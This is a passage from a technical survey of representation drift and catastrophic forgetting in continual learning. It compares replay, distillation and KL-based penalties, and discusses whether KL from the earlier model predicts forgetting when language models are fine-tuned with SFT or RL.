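Adding STAR to four replay methods raised average accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons. Simple replay gained the most. With 100 stored images, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks rose from 36.4% to 51.5%. For DER++, a stronger method that also matches stored outputs, STAR raised accuracy from 57.7% to 61.8%, while adding a version of EWC instead lowered it to 55.8%. On the harder miniImageNet, the same version of EWC usually helped a little, so a weight penalty can still be useful when replay is available.

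The inputs used to compute the penalty mattered more than anything else in STAR. Eskandar and colleagues measured the accuracy of DER++ on CIFAR-10 with the penalty computed on stored images, current-task images, or both.

| Images for the penalty | 100 stored | 200 stored | 500 stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 57.5 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Stored images | 61.8 | 68.6 | 76.5 |
| Current images | 24.3 | 30.3 | 34.1 |
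| Both | 58.9 | 52.6 | 75.5 |

When the penalty used only current images, accuracy fell by more than half, even though DER++ was still replaying old ones. Eskandar and colleagues suggest that the network is still learning the current images, so there is little reason to keep its outputs for them stable. Learning without Forgetting also uses new images, but it keeps only the outputs for old classes stable and lets those for new classes change freely.

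### When distillation holds back new learning

An output penalty can preserve old answers that the network ought to change. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) reports an example from simulated robot-hand tasks. A squared-error penalty, which the paper interprets as a KL between two narrow Gaussians, kept the robot's actions close to those of its pre-trained policy. This prevented forgetting when the policy came from expert demonstrations, but it could hinder improvement when the initial policy was poor.

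Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamic Representations via An Optimally-Weighted Maximum Mean Discrepancy Optimization Framework*, call this over-regularisation and regard it as a significant weakness of distillation in general, which is too broad a claim. In four of Li and Hoiem's seven pairs of tasks, the output penalty gave higher accuracy on the new task than fine-tuning, by up to 1.7 points. In the worst case, accuracy was one point lower. Most of their new tasks had only five or six thousand training images, so the old model's outputs probably helped to prevent overfitting. Distillation is more likely to hold back learning when the new data are plentiful or contradict those outputs.

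Huang and colleagues propose penalising changes in features at every layer. They run stored images through the old and new networks, measure the maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets of features at each layer, and add up the results using weights that are learned during training and sum to 1. The measure stays finite for ordinary encoders, but it compares whole batches, so it can miss a swap like the one in the earlier example. The method also matches stored outputs image by image, as DER++ does, which would help catch such a swap.

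The objective does not support their interpretation of the learned weights as the importance of each layer for old tasks. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss, most easily by shifting weight away from the layers that have changed most. If two layers have discrepancies of 0.9 and 0.1, equal weights give a penalty of 0.5. Moving all the weight to the layer that changed less reduces the penalty to 0.1 without restoring any features. The method may well leave more room for new learning, but it does so by relaxing the penalty where the representations are drifting fastest, whether or not the old tasks depend on those layers.

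## When representation drift is harmless and when stopping it costs new learning

Penalising drift makes sense only if drift causes forgetting. When accuracy on an old task falls, the encoder may have lost information the task needs, or it may have kept that information in a form the old head cannot use. In the second case, a new head would restore accuracy without restricting the encoder.

### Retraining only the head

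Linear probing separates these two faults. After the later training, the researcher freezes the encoder, trains a new linear head on the old task's labelled data, and measures accuracy on that task's test data. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) defines representation forgetting as the drop in this accuracy between the end of the old task and a later point.

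In one of their examples, training only changes the order of the features. The old head then multiplies each feature by a weight learned for a different one, and its accuracy can collapse. The probe loses no accuracy, because a new head can learn the new order.

In one experiment, a residual network was trained on two tasks split from CIFAR-10, one after the other, with no protection against forgetting. Accuracy on the first task fell from 85% to 64%. The probe's accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%, so the outdated head accounts for most of the loss. The features still change a great deal in this setting. An earlier study measured the change by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among a set of inputs and equals 1 if the pattern is unchanged. In the network's last block, CKA between the old and new features was 0.22.

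The same contrast appears in a sequence of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, where the network is given the task each image belongs to. The table gives percentage accuracy on the first task.

| Training | Just after the task | At the end, original head | At the end, new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.2 | 20.8 | 64.8 |
| Output distillation | 82.1 | 36.2 | 70.1 |
| Replay, 5 images per class | 82.7 | 52.1 | 74.2 |
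| Replay, 20 images per class | 82.4 | 61.3 | 76.0 |

The gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 40 points with the original heads to 11 with new ones, so much of the benefit of these defences comes from keeping the encoder and head matched. But the unprotected network lost about 17 points that no linear head could recover, which is substantial, though much less than the 61 points lost at the output.

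If the information survives, a few old images may be enough to recover it. Davari and colleagues trained another network without replay, using a loss that pulls the features of same-class images together. After training, they took five old images per class, averaged their features, and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. Mean accuracy over the ten tasks was 53.9%, against 54.8% for a network that replayed five images per class throughout training.

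### How much of a task's contribution survives

A probe can do well on an old task because the encoder remembers that task, or because other tasks taught it features that happen to work there too. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, try to separate the two. They divide the loss of accuracy by the amount the network had gained from the task:

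relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

Suppose a task has five classes. Before training on it, the network's head scores 20%, which is chance, but a probe already scores 65% because it can use features learned on earlier tasks. Training raises both to 85%. Later tasks then reduce the head to 25% and the probe to 68%. The head has lost 60 points and the probe only 17, but relative forgetting, the loss divided by the gain from training, is 92% for the head and 85% for the probe.

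Hess and colleagues divided miniImageNet into 20 tasks of five classes each, trained on 19 and held one out. Except for the first few tasks, plain training lost nearly everything it had gained from a task, both in the representation and at the output.

They also trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. For the second to ninth tasks, the network that had seen the task had a probe accuracy 12 to 17 points higher just after training on it. By the end of the sequence, this advantage had shrunk to between 0.2 and 2.3 points, with standard errors of about one point, so the network that had never seen the task was almost as good a basis for learning it.

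The two studies agree about most of the facts but differ in what they count as forgetting. Probe accuracy is the right measure for a hospital that can retrain the model's head on old scans and wants to know how well the result will work. Relative forgetting is the better measure of whether an encoder accumulates knowledge. Davari and colleagues took many of their measurements on the first task, where Hess and colleagues also found less relative forgetting. The difference between the measures matters most for material that later data do not cover. If only one hospital's scans show a rare disease, the encoder is unlikely to relearn the disease's features in later training, and probe accuracy would probably fall much further than it did in these benchmarks.

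To see whether the lost features had any wider use, Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the encoder after every task, trained a probe on the combined features of all the copies, and tested it on the held-out task. The table gives the average probe accuracy on each task just after training on that task, and the gain on the held-out task over a randomly initialised network, in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy on new tasks | Gain on the unseen task |
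|---|---|---|
| No protection | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Copies of every encoder | 86.4 | 36.5 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| Weight penalty (MAS) | 79.2 | 25.9 |
| Output distillation | 85.2 | 32.1 |
| Separate weights per task (PackNet) | 79.2 | 19.5 |

The copies did much better than the unprotected network, so drift had destroyed generally useful features. Output distillation kept a good part of these features and lowered accuracy on new tasks by less than a point. The weight penalty lowered it by almost seven points and kept few of the features. PackNet, which reserves some of the weights for each task, forgets nothing, but its features were the least useful on the unseen task.

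### Measuring drift up to a linear map

A probe's accuracy is hard to analyse mathematically, because it depends on training a new classifier. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, propose a substitute that compares the features directly. Their representation discrepancy is

D = min over T of max over x of ‖h_old(x) − T h_new(x)‖

where x runs over the old task's training inputs, h gives the features at a chosen layer, and T is any square matrix. In words: find the linear map that best turns the new features back into the old ones, and record the largest error that remains on any input.

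If D is zero, every linear head C on the old features has an exact counterpart CT on the new ones, so a probe can do at least as well as before on those inputs. Reordering or rotating the features gives D = 0. Adding a constant to a feature generally makes D nonzero because T has no constant term, although a head with a bias could absorb the change. A large D doesn't prove forgetting either, since one unusual scan can determine the maximum.

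The main theorem limits D in terms of the drift one layer below:

D ≤ μ c R × (ω² + ω) / (ω² + 1)

R is the length of the longest old feature vector, and ω is the largest movement in the layer below, divided by the length of the longest old feature vector in that layer. The constants μ and c, both at least 1, describe how much the old network's layers shrink their inputs. The proof assumes that a linear map can turn each layer's new weights into its old ones.

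If drift grows steadily with the number of tasks, the bound rises, peaks at ω ≈ 2.4 and then settles at μcR. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a phase of forgetting followed by a phase of saturation. But the saturated bound gives no information about the particular network, because choosing T = 0 already shows that D can never exceed R, and μcR is at least R. The theorem is informative only for small drift. At ω = 0.1, for example, the fraction is 0.11, so the discrepancy must be small unless μ and c are large.

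The experiments are better evidence for the two phases. On CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, each split into 50 tasks, probe accuracy on the first task fell during roughly the next ten tasks and then levelled off. On CIFAR-100, deeper layers lost more and levelled off sooner, while wider networks took longer to level off. The plateau would also fit the findings of Hess and colleagues if the features that remained were mostly ones the network kept learning from later tasks.

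### A penalty that allows linear changes

Gu, Shim and Shkurti, in *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection*, turn the same idea into a training loss. For each image, they penalise

‖A h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖²

where h_old is a frozen copy of the encoder from the end of the previous task. Training adjusts the matrix A along with the new encoder and starts it afresh for each task. A constant entry in the feature vector lets A add a constant as well.

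The penalty preserves linear separability, so a flat boundary can still separate the old classes. Suppose the old features z satisfy w·z > b for one class and w·z < b for another. If the penalty is close to zero, z is approximately Az′, where z′ is the new feature vector for the same input. Since w·(Az′) = (Aᵀw)·z′, the direction Aᵀw separates the two classes in the new space with the same threshold b.

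New classes can use feature directions that the old classes do not use. On CIFAR-100, Gu and colleagues found that a network trained jointly on ten classes needed about 10 of its 512 feature directions for classification, and one trained on all 100 classes needed about 80. The encoder can spread new classes along an unused direction while A multiplies that direction by zero, so the penalty does not rise.

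A KL penalty would discourage many of these changes. The KL divergence stays the same if one invertible map transforms both distributions, but drift transforms only the new one. Suppose the old encoder produces two independent Gaussian features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and training swaps them. A matrix that swaps them back reduces Gu and colleagues' penalty to zero, but the marginal KL is 49 nats in either direction. If training doubles a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, the reverse KL is 0.81 nats and the forward KL is 0.32, although halving the head's weight would restore every output.

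The marginal KL also allows some changes that no linear map can undo. Suppose three equally common diseases have the representations −1, 0 and +1. The disease at −1 moves to 0, the one at 0 moves to +1, and the one at +1 moves to −1. The marginal distribution is unchanged, so the KL is zero, but the best A and constant still leave a mean squared error of 0.5.

Gu and colleagues compared their penalty with exact feature matching, which is equivalent to fixing A as the identity matrix. They added each to DER++, the replay method that also matches stored outputs, and applied it to both new and replayed images. The table gives final accuracy in percent when the network must choose among all classes.

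| Data set | Stored images | No feature penalty | Exact matching | Matching up to a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 38.9 | 43.8 | 47.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 52.7 | 56.6 | 57.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 4,000 | 41.2 | 42.4 | 43.4 |

Exact matching, which restricts all drift, was better than no restriction in every case. Allowing linear changes was better still, especially with few stored images. Replacing the linear map A with a small nonlinear network brought no consistent improvement.

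CKA measurements suggest that exact matching did worse because it preserved the features of new classes as well as old ones. The network was only beginning to learn the new classes, so their old features were of little use. The linear map preserved the features of old classes and let those of new classes change. However, it does not keep an old head working, so these experiments relied on replay to update the head.

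### Anchoring old representations during replay

Two studies from 2026 tested what happens when an anchor restricts the representations of old tasks that replay already protects. Their conclusions sound opposed because one emphasises the harm to new learning and the other the reduction in forgetting.

Si and Qin divided 100 ImageNet classes into 20 tasks of five and told the network which task each image belonged to. They stored 300 images per class for replay and trained ten networks for each condition. Replay alone kept accuracy on the first task high even though the representations drifted, and much of that drift preserved the relations between images. After 19 further tasks, CKA, which compares these relations, was still about 0.68 to 0.80 in the last three of the network's four stages, although the individual feature vectors had changed far more.

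They then recorded the features of a fixed set of images from the first task, at the third and fourth stages, and penalised the squared distance from these values during all later tasks. Stronger penalties reduced drift but left accuracy on the first task about the same, and they lowered the accuracy the network reached on each new task while learning it.

Si and Qin do not conclude that drift itself helps learning. The penalty changes the whole optimisation problem, so it may block useful changes for reasons unrelated to drift. A different anchor might interfere less with new learning. Their anchor fixed every feature at two stages of the network, even where a head could have adapted to a linear change in the features.

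Kazanskii began with a correlation between forgetting and representation flux, the paper's term for the movement of a sample's representation from one epoch to the next. A simple classifier used flux to pick out the samples the network had stopped classifying correctly during the same interval. Its AUC was 0.73 on handwritten digits, 0.70 on pictures of clothing and 0.77 on CIFAR-10, but 0.51 on TinyImageNet, which is no better than guessing. On the digits, flux peaked at each change of task and forgetting peaked one epoch later. This order was less clear on the other data sets.

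The remedy, FlowLess-R, adds a squared-distance penalty, with weight λ, that keeps each replay image's feature vector close to the one it had when it entered the memory. In these experiments, the network had to choose among all classes seen so far without being told which task an image came from. With simple replay, the best λ reduced forgetting by 6.0 to 8.7 points across the four data sets. With DER++, it reduced forgetting by 13.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 19.1 on TinyImageNet, but by less than 1.5 points on the digit and clothing data sets.

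These gains do not show that flux causes forgetting. The largest gain came on TinyImageNet, where flux alone did not identify the forgotten samples at all. In addition, FlowLess-R limits total distance from a fixed point, while flux measures movement over one epoch.

The published averages also reveal a cost. Forgetting here means the fall from a task's best accuracy to its final accuracy, averaged over all tasks but the last. With T tasks,

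average best accuracy = final accuracy + ((T − 1)/T) × forgetting

The table applies this formula with T = 5. All figures are percentages or percentage points, without the anchor and then with it.

| Data and replay method | λ | Forgetting | Final accuracy | Average best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple replay | 1 | 32.7 → 24.0 | 73.0 → 79.8 | 99.1 → 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, simple replay | 0.3 | 27.8 → 19.3 | 37.8 → 38.9 | 60.0 → 54.4 |
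| CIFAR-10, DER++ | 3 | 25.8 → 12.2 | 43.2 → 49.7 | 63.8 → 59.4 |

On the digit tasks, the KL penalty reduced forgetting without reducing new learning. On CIFAR-10 with simple replay, most of the apparent reduction in forgetting came from the network learning less in the first place, and final accuracy hardly changed. With DER++, the network also learned less, but its final accuracy was much higher than without the penalty. On TinyImageNet, the penalty raised DER++'s final accuracy by 5.6 points but lowered its average best accuracy by roughly 10 to 13 points, depending on the number of tasks.

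Both studies therefore found that an anchor can reduce new learning on natural images, but they differ in how much forgetting replay left to prevent. Si and Qin stored many images and supplied the task's identity, so replay alone already prevented forgetting on the first task. In Kazanskii's experiments, simple replay still left 28 to 57 points of forgetting. The benefit of FlowLess-R shrank on digits and clothing as the memory grew, which is consistent with an anchor helping less when replay leaves less forgetting, but it increased on TinyImageNet.

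The choice of layer may also matter, since earlier layers may need more freedom to adapt. Kazanskii anchored only the features just before the head, which gave 78.3% accuracy on the digits, averaged over the values of λ. On the same average, anchoring all three hidden layers gave 75.8%, and anchoring only the first gave 72.8%.

Like output distillation, a weight penalty strong enough to preserve old behaviour can hold back new learning. Davari and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet and then on indoor scenes, birds and flowers. Strong EWC preserved the ImageNet features better than any other method they compared. But its accuracy just after learning each new task was 42.1% on scenes, 38.3% on birds and 79.1% on flowers, compared with 56.9%, 54.5% and 89.3% for plain fine-tuning.

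### Letting the features move and updating the record

Instead of anchoring the features to stored class Gaussians, a method can let the features move and correct the Gaussians afterwards.

AdaGauss, the method of Rypeść and colleagues, updates the stored Gaussians of old classes using a map from old features to new ones, which it learns from the new task's images. After each task, it draws 10,000 points from each old class's Gaussian, passes them through the map, and replaces the stored mean and covariance with those of the mapped points.

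Rypeść and colleagues used KL to evaluate their method, not as a penalty. They computed the true distribution of each old class under the current encoder, which requires the old images, and measured its symmetrical KL (both directions combined) from the stored Gaussian. This was about 72% lower for their method than for EFC, an earlier method that updates only the means. The distance between the true and stored means was about 29% lower, and the distance between the covariances was about 39% lower.

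The KL between the stored record and the true distribution is small when the record is accurate, however far the features have moved. In the earlier example of a feature that rises by 10, a KL penalty would be 50 nats. If the method updates the stored mean to 9.9, this KL is 0.005 nats.

FeCAM and DS-AL prevent drift entirely by freezing the encoder after the first task, while EFC and AdaGauss keep training it. Comparing them shows how much accuracy methods lose by preventing drift. The table gives their final accuracy in percent on 100 ImageNet classes, with training from scratch.

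| Method | Encoder | Ten tasks | Twenty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeCAM | Frozen | 38.7 | 29.0 |
| DS-AL | Frozen | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| EFC | Trained, means updated | 47.4 | 35.8 |
| AdaGauss | Trained, means and covariances updated | 51.1 | 42.6 |

Accuracy improved when the encoder was allowed to drift and the drift was tracked accurately. Allowing drift was not enough by itself, since EFC, which allows it, scored about the same as DS-AL, which freezes its encoder. As on CIFAR-100, accuracy collapsed without updated means, falling from 51.1% to 23.9% over ten tasks, far below both methods with frozen encoders. When the encoder was pre-trained, training it further sometimes helped little. On aircraft photographs split into twenty tasks, for example, AdaGauss reached 34.8% and DS-AL 34.2%.

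AdaGauss still restrains the encoder during training, using a squared-error penalty applied after a small trainable network transforms the new features. The penalty is similar to backward feature projection but nonlinear, and it gave higher accuracy than output distillation by 1.4 points on CIFAR-100, 0.9 on the ImageNet classes and 4.0 on bird photographs.

*Two-Way Is Better Than One* trains the maps in both directions during the task itself. Map D turns new features into old ones and constrains the encoder, as in backward feature projection. Map A turns old features into new ones and is later used to update the stored Gaussians. Another loss makes the maps approximate inverses of each other, so that A(D(z)) ≈ z for new features and D(A(z)) ≈ z for old ones. Without this loss, a map could flatten a direction in which the features vary little, and the stored Gaussians would lose any class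 difference along that direction.

The paper proves that a decision between two old classes stays the same as long as errors in their updated means and covariances shift the log-odds by less than the original margin. It reports less forgetting and higher accuracy than earlier methods when training starts from scratch, but only competitive results on fine-grained classes when training starts from a pre-trained encoder.

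Updating the record can also fail badly. In the same paper's comparison, ADC, which estimates drift by altering new images until they resemble old classes, reached 46.5% on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, compared with 34.9% for FeTrIL, which freezes the encoder. On TinyImageNet in twenty tasks, ADC fell to 18.1% while FeTrIL reached 25.9%. The methods that update the record all learn about drift from new images only. If scans of an old disease lie far from anything in the new data, the map has to extrapolate.

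Updating the stored Gaussians cannot separate classes that the encoder has merged. Rypeść and colleagues acknowledge that old classes may begin to overlap, because their classification loss separates only the current task's classes. If two equally common old diseases end up with identical feature distributions, the stored Gaussians could match the true ones exactly, with a KL of zero, and the classifier would still be right about those diseases only half of the time.

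## Whether KL from the earlier model predicts forgetting in language models

Recent studies of forgetting in language models mostly compare output distributions, so they give only indirect evidence about representations. In a language model, the encoder is the stack of layers that turns the text so far into a feature vector, and the head turns that vector into a probability for each possible next token. With a fixed head, a large output KL is a sign that the representations have changed, but a small one doesn't show that they haven't. Full fine-tuning also trains the head, so even a large output KL may not come from the representations. If output KL predicts forgetting, a penalty on representations might help by limiting output KL, but the KL between representation distributions may not predict forgetting as well.

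### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that the KL between the old and new models' outputs on inputs from the new task predicts how much a model forgets. They reached this conclusion by comparing supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) that gave a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Their main RL algorithm, GRPO, which they ran without a KL penalty, samples a group of answers to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

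Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen language model with 3 billion parameters on maths problems, chemistry questions or calls to software tools. Learning rates and batch sizes affect both learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of models each with RL and SFT and compared the best trade-offs. As RL raised accuracy on the new task, average accuracy on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed. SFT could reach similar accuracy, but only by losing old abilities. The loss was worst when the new task was maths, where even small gains came with a sharp fall on the other benchmarks. RL and SFT differed in the same way when a robot model learned to pick up a can and was tested on whether it could still open and close drawers. With SFT on the chemistry questions, models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off as the smaller model.

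### A task with many right answers

Training language models hundreds of times takes too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause in a small network. They first trained it on 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing, and then on digits alone. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing. In the digit task, called ParityMNIST, any digit with the same parity as the one in the picture is correct, so for a picture of a 4, the network can answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8.

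RL rewarded any correct answer, while SFT used particular labels. One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another randomly chose 0 or 4 for each even digit and 1 or 5 for each odd one. Each method produced about 500 results, including those from networks saved partway through training. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting as a function of each possible predictor. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

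| Change between the old and new networks | R² |
|---|---|
| Outputs on digits, forward KL | 0.96 |
| Outputs on digits, reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Outputs on digits, total variation | 0.80 |
| Outputs on digits, L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Weights, L1 distance | 0.34 |
| Weights, L2 distance weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activations, L1 distance | 0.52 |
| Activations, L2 distance | 0.55 |

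When forgetting was plotted against forward KL, SFT and RL fell on the same curve, as did the two sets of SFT labels. Reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well. The poor fit of the Fisher-weighted distance is more surprising. The Fisher information was computed on the old task's inputs, so the distance should approximate the output KL on clothing, which is closer to what forgetting means. The fit was probably poor because the approximation holds only near the old weights and the changes were too large.

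In the language models, a quadratic function of forward KL fit forgetting with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

### Labels chosen to keep the KL small

To test whether KL was more than a correlate, Shenfeld and colleagues constructed "oracle" labels that are always correct and otherwise as close as possible to the old network's outputs. For any distribution q that gives wrong answers no probability,

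KL(q‖old) = KL(q‖old, restricted to correct answers) − ln(old probability of a correct answer)

The last term does not depend on q, so the KL is smallest when q keeps the old network's relative preferences among the correct answers. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the old network gives each even digit probability 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. The oracle then draws each even digit with probability 0.2, and the reverse KL is 0.11 nats. Always labelling the picture 0 gives a reverse KL of 1.71 nats.

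The forward KL is infinite for any network that gives wrong answers a probability of exactly zero, but trained networks do not reach zero. If the new network spreads a total probability of 0.001 evenly over the answers it was not trained to give, the forward KL is 0.37 nats with the oracle labels and 5.5 nats with the label 0.

SFT on oracle labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network caused about as much forgetting as the RL had, so the distribution a network learns seems to matter more than the algorithm used to train it. These experiments are stronger evidence than the curves because they change the KL deliberately. However, labels close to the old outputs probably also require smaller changes to weights and activations, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of KL from the effects of these other changes.

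The same formula explains why RL tends to stay close to the old model. RL samples answers from the model and reinforces the correct ones, which leaves the correct answers' relative probabilities mostly unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for suitable families of distributions, RL with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL(new‖old). They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet the proof's conditions.

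The last term also sets a minimum for any algorithm. To become always right, a model must move at least 0.11 nats if it already answers correctly 90% of the time, and at least 3.9 nats if it answers correctly 2% of the time.

### What the activation distances leave open

Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the KL between representation distributions, either for single inputs or for a whole data set. They compared activations only by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, and L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance. The weak fits for activations, 0.52 and 0.55, are therefore not direct evidence against penalising the KL between representation distributions.

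The result is still informative about the per-input KL with equal, fixed variances, because that KL is proportional to the squared L2 distance. A quadratic curve in L2 distance already includes this relation, so this KL would probably fit about as poorly as the L2 distance did. The marginal KL, or a per-input KL with learned variances, could fit better or worse.

When forgetting was plotted against activation change, SFT and RL followed different curves, so the same amount of change came with different amounts of forgetting. We would expect this if some of the change is in directions that do not affect the head's output.

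Shenfeld and colleagues also ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through language models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task, and compared which paragraphs had similar representations before and after training. Their measure, a version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours, was 0.94 for RL and 0.56 for SFT, where 1 means no change. SFT therefore changed the relations between representations of texts that had nothing to do with the new task. But this compares two training methods, and does not test whether, among models trained in the same way, those whose representations drift more also forget more.

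### Answers that the model generates itself

Chen and colleagues, whose Gaussian simulations appeared earlier, doubt that KL fully explains why RL forgets less. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one task and measured the average accuracy loss on the others. The table gives the gain on the new task and the loss on the rest, in percentage points, for the larger model of each family. A negative loss means that accuracy improved slightly.

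| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

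The retained tasks included two safety benchmarks, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, because fine-tuning often weakens a model's safety training. The published losses are averages, so they do not show how much safety declined. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) measured safety directly in safety-trained models that then learned school maths. Rewards for safety and helpfulness fell as the KL from the safety-trained model grew, though larger models lost less.

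GRPO as Chen and colleagues used it differs from SFT in three ways: it trains on the model's own current answers (on-policy data), it includes a KL penalty, and it weights each answer by how its reward compares with the group's. Reducing the penalty's coefficient β from 0.05 to 0 gave similar gains and losses, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that lacks the group comparison learned less but forgot about as little in most cases. That leaves on-policy data as the main explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing four training objectives on the chemistry questions. Models trained with the two on-policy objectives retained more, whether or not the objective also used wrong answers as negative examples.

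The data can be somewhat out of date without causing much forgetting. SFT on correct answers from the initial model still caused a lot of forgetting, but Chen and colleagues found little or none in Qwen models that generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

In an appendix, they tested the KL explanation on 18 runs of smaller models. The correlation between KL(old‖new) and the average drop in performance on other tasks was 0.52. RL had the smallest KL and the smallest drop in all six combinations of model and task. But KL was much worse at predicting which of two kinds of SFT would forget more, one trained on the initial model's answers and the other on a larger model's. The kind with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six combinations. When Llama learned general knowledge, for example, the SFT run with a KL of 39.3 dropped 34.6 points, while the one with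 a KL of 48.4 dropped 28.9.

Some of this disorder may come from pooling different tasks. KL was far higher for arithmetic puzzles than for the other tasks, possibly because the answers were longer and KL adds up over tokens. One RL run on puzzles had a KL of 70.6 and lost nothing, while an SFT run on general knowledge had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points. The correlation also depends partly on the contrast between RL and SFT, and it falls to 0.37 without the six RL runs.

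### News stories and biomedical documents

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) looked for the same relation when models learn facts from documents. They trained models on two collections, one of 5,000 invented news stories that contradict what a model already knows and one of 3,226 biomedical documents. They measured the average KL per token on the training documents and correlated it with forgetting in instruction following and maths.

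| Model | News, instructions | News, maths | Biomedical, instructions | Biomedical, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.54 | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.50 | −0.55 | −0.40 |

All four correlations are positive for the news stories, and three of four are negative for the biomedical documents. Each correlation comes from only six runs, as Padmanabhan and colleagues point out. With so few runs, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. There was also less forgetting to predict on the biomedical documents. Ordinary fine-tuning left Llama's instruction-following score unchanged at 85.25%. The results don't support a general law, but they are too imprecise to refute one.

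They also suggest why KL alone might not predict forgetting. Fine-tuning mostly damaged instruction following, maths and coding, which are the skills these models had gained in post-training, the stage after they learn from general text. Across tasks, the correlation between a model's gain in post-training and its later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 for three models and 0.56 for the fourth. The same KL could therefore accompany very different amounts of forgetting, depending on which abilities a benchmark tests.

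### KL on earlier tasks' inputs

The studies above mostly measure KL on new material. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the relevant KL is the one on old material, and prove a bound for it:

loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B × √( (H/2) × average KL(old‖new) per token )

Here B is the range of possible rewards and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. The KL is measured on old questions, at each point in answers the old model generates. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, as in the bound for alignment, and the fact that the KL for a whole answer is the sum of the KLs for its tokens. With B = 1 and answers of 100 tokens, a KL of 0.0002 nats per token limits the loss to 0.1. At 0.02 nats per token the limit is 1, which the loss can't exceed anyway.

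Luo and colleagues trained models that read both images and text on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts. To avoid tasks the models had effectively learned already, they chose recent data sets on which the models initially did badly. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, just after training on each task and after all five, with backward transfer computed from the two averages.

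| Method | 2 billion parameters: after task / final / transfer | 4 billion parameters: after task / final / transfer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.5 / 35.3 / −27.8 | 62.8 / 40.3 / −28.1 |
| GRPO | 55.9 / 44.3 / −14.5 | 59.3 / 48.5 / −13.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty on new inputs | 48.8 / 42.3 / −8.1 | 58.7 / 52.2 / −8.2 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 64.7 / 49.9 / −18.5 | 70.1 / 55.9 / −17.7 |
| CPO, their own method | 65.3 / 53.8 / −14.4 | 69.7 / 67.3 / −3.0 |

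Models trained with RL did forget, though only about half to two thirds as much as those trained with SFT. In Luo and colleagues' results, the KL penalty on new inputs reduced forgetting by about six points at both model sizes, although they say it fails to reduce forgetting. On the larger model, the penalty reduced new learning only slightly and raised final accuracy by 3.7 points. On the smaller model, it lowered accuracy on new tasks by seven points and also lowered final accuracy.

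CPO is designed to limit the KL on old inputs without storing them. After each task it marks the weights that moved most, and during later tasks it penalises the absolute change in those weights. The derivation approximates the KL with Fisher information, as EWC does, and shows that under simplifying assumptions a weight's expected squared movement is proportional to its Fisher information. Luo and colleagues measured a much lower KL on earlier tasks' inputs with CPO than with GSPO.

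The ablation of CPO on the 4-billion-parameter model makes it doubtful that the KL argument explains the whole benefit. The KL approximation gives a penalty on squared changes, but training with that penalty reached a final accuracy of only 57.4%, hardly better than GSPO. Penalising absolute changes in randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%. CPO's success required both its choice of weights and the absolute penalty, and the absolute penalty does not come from the KL.

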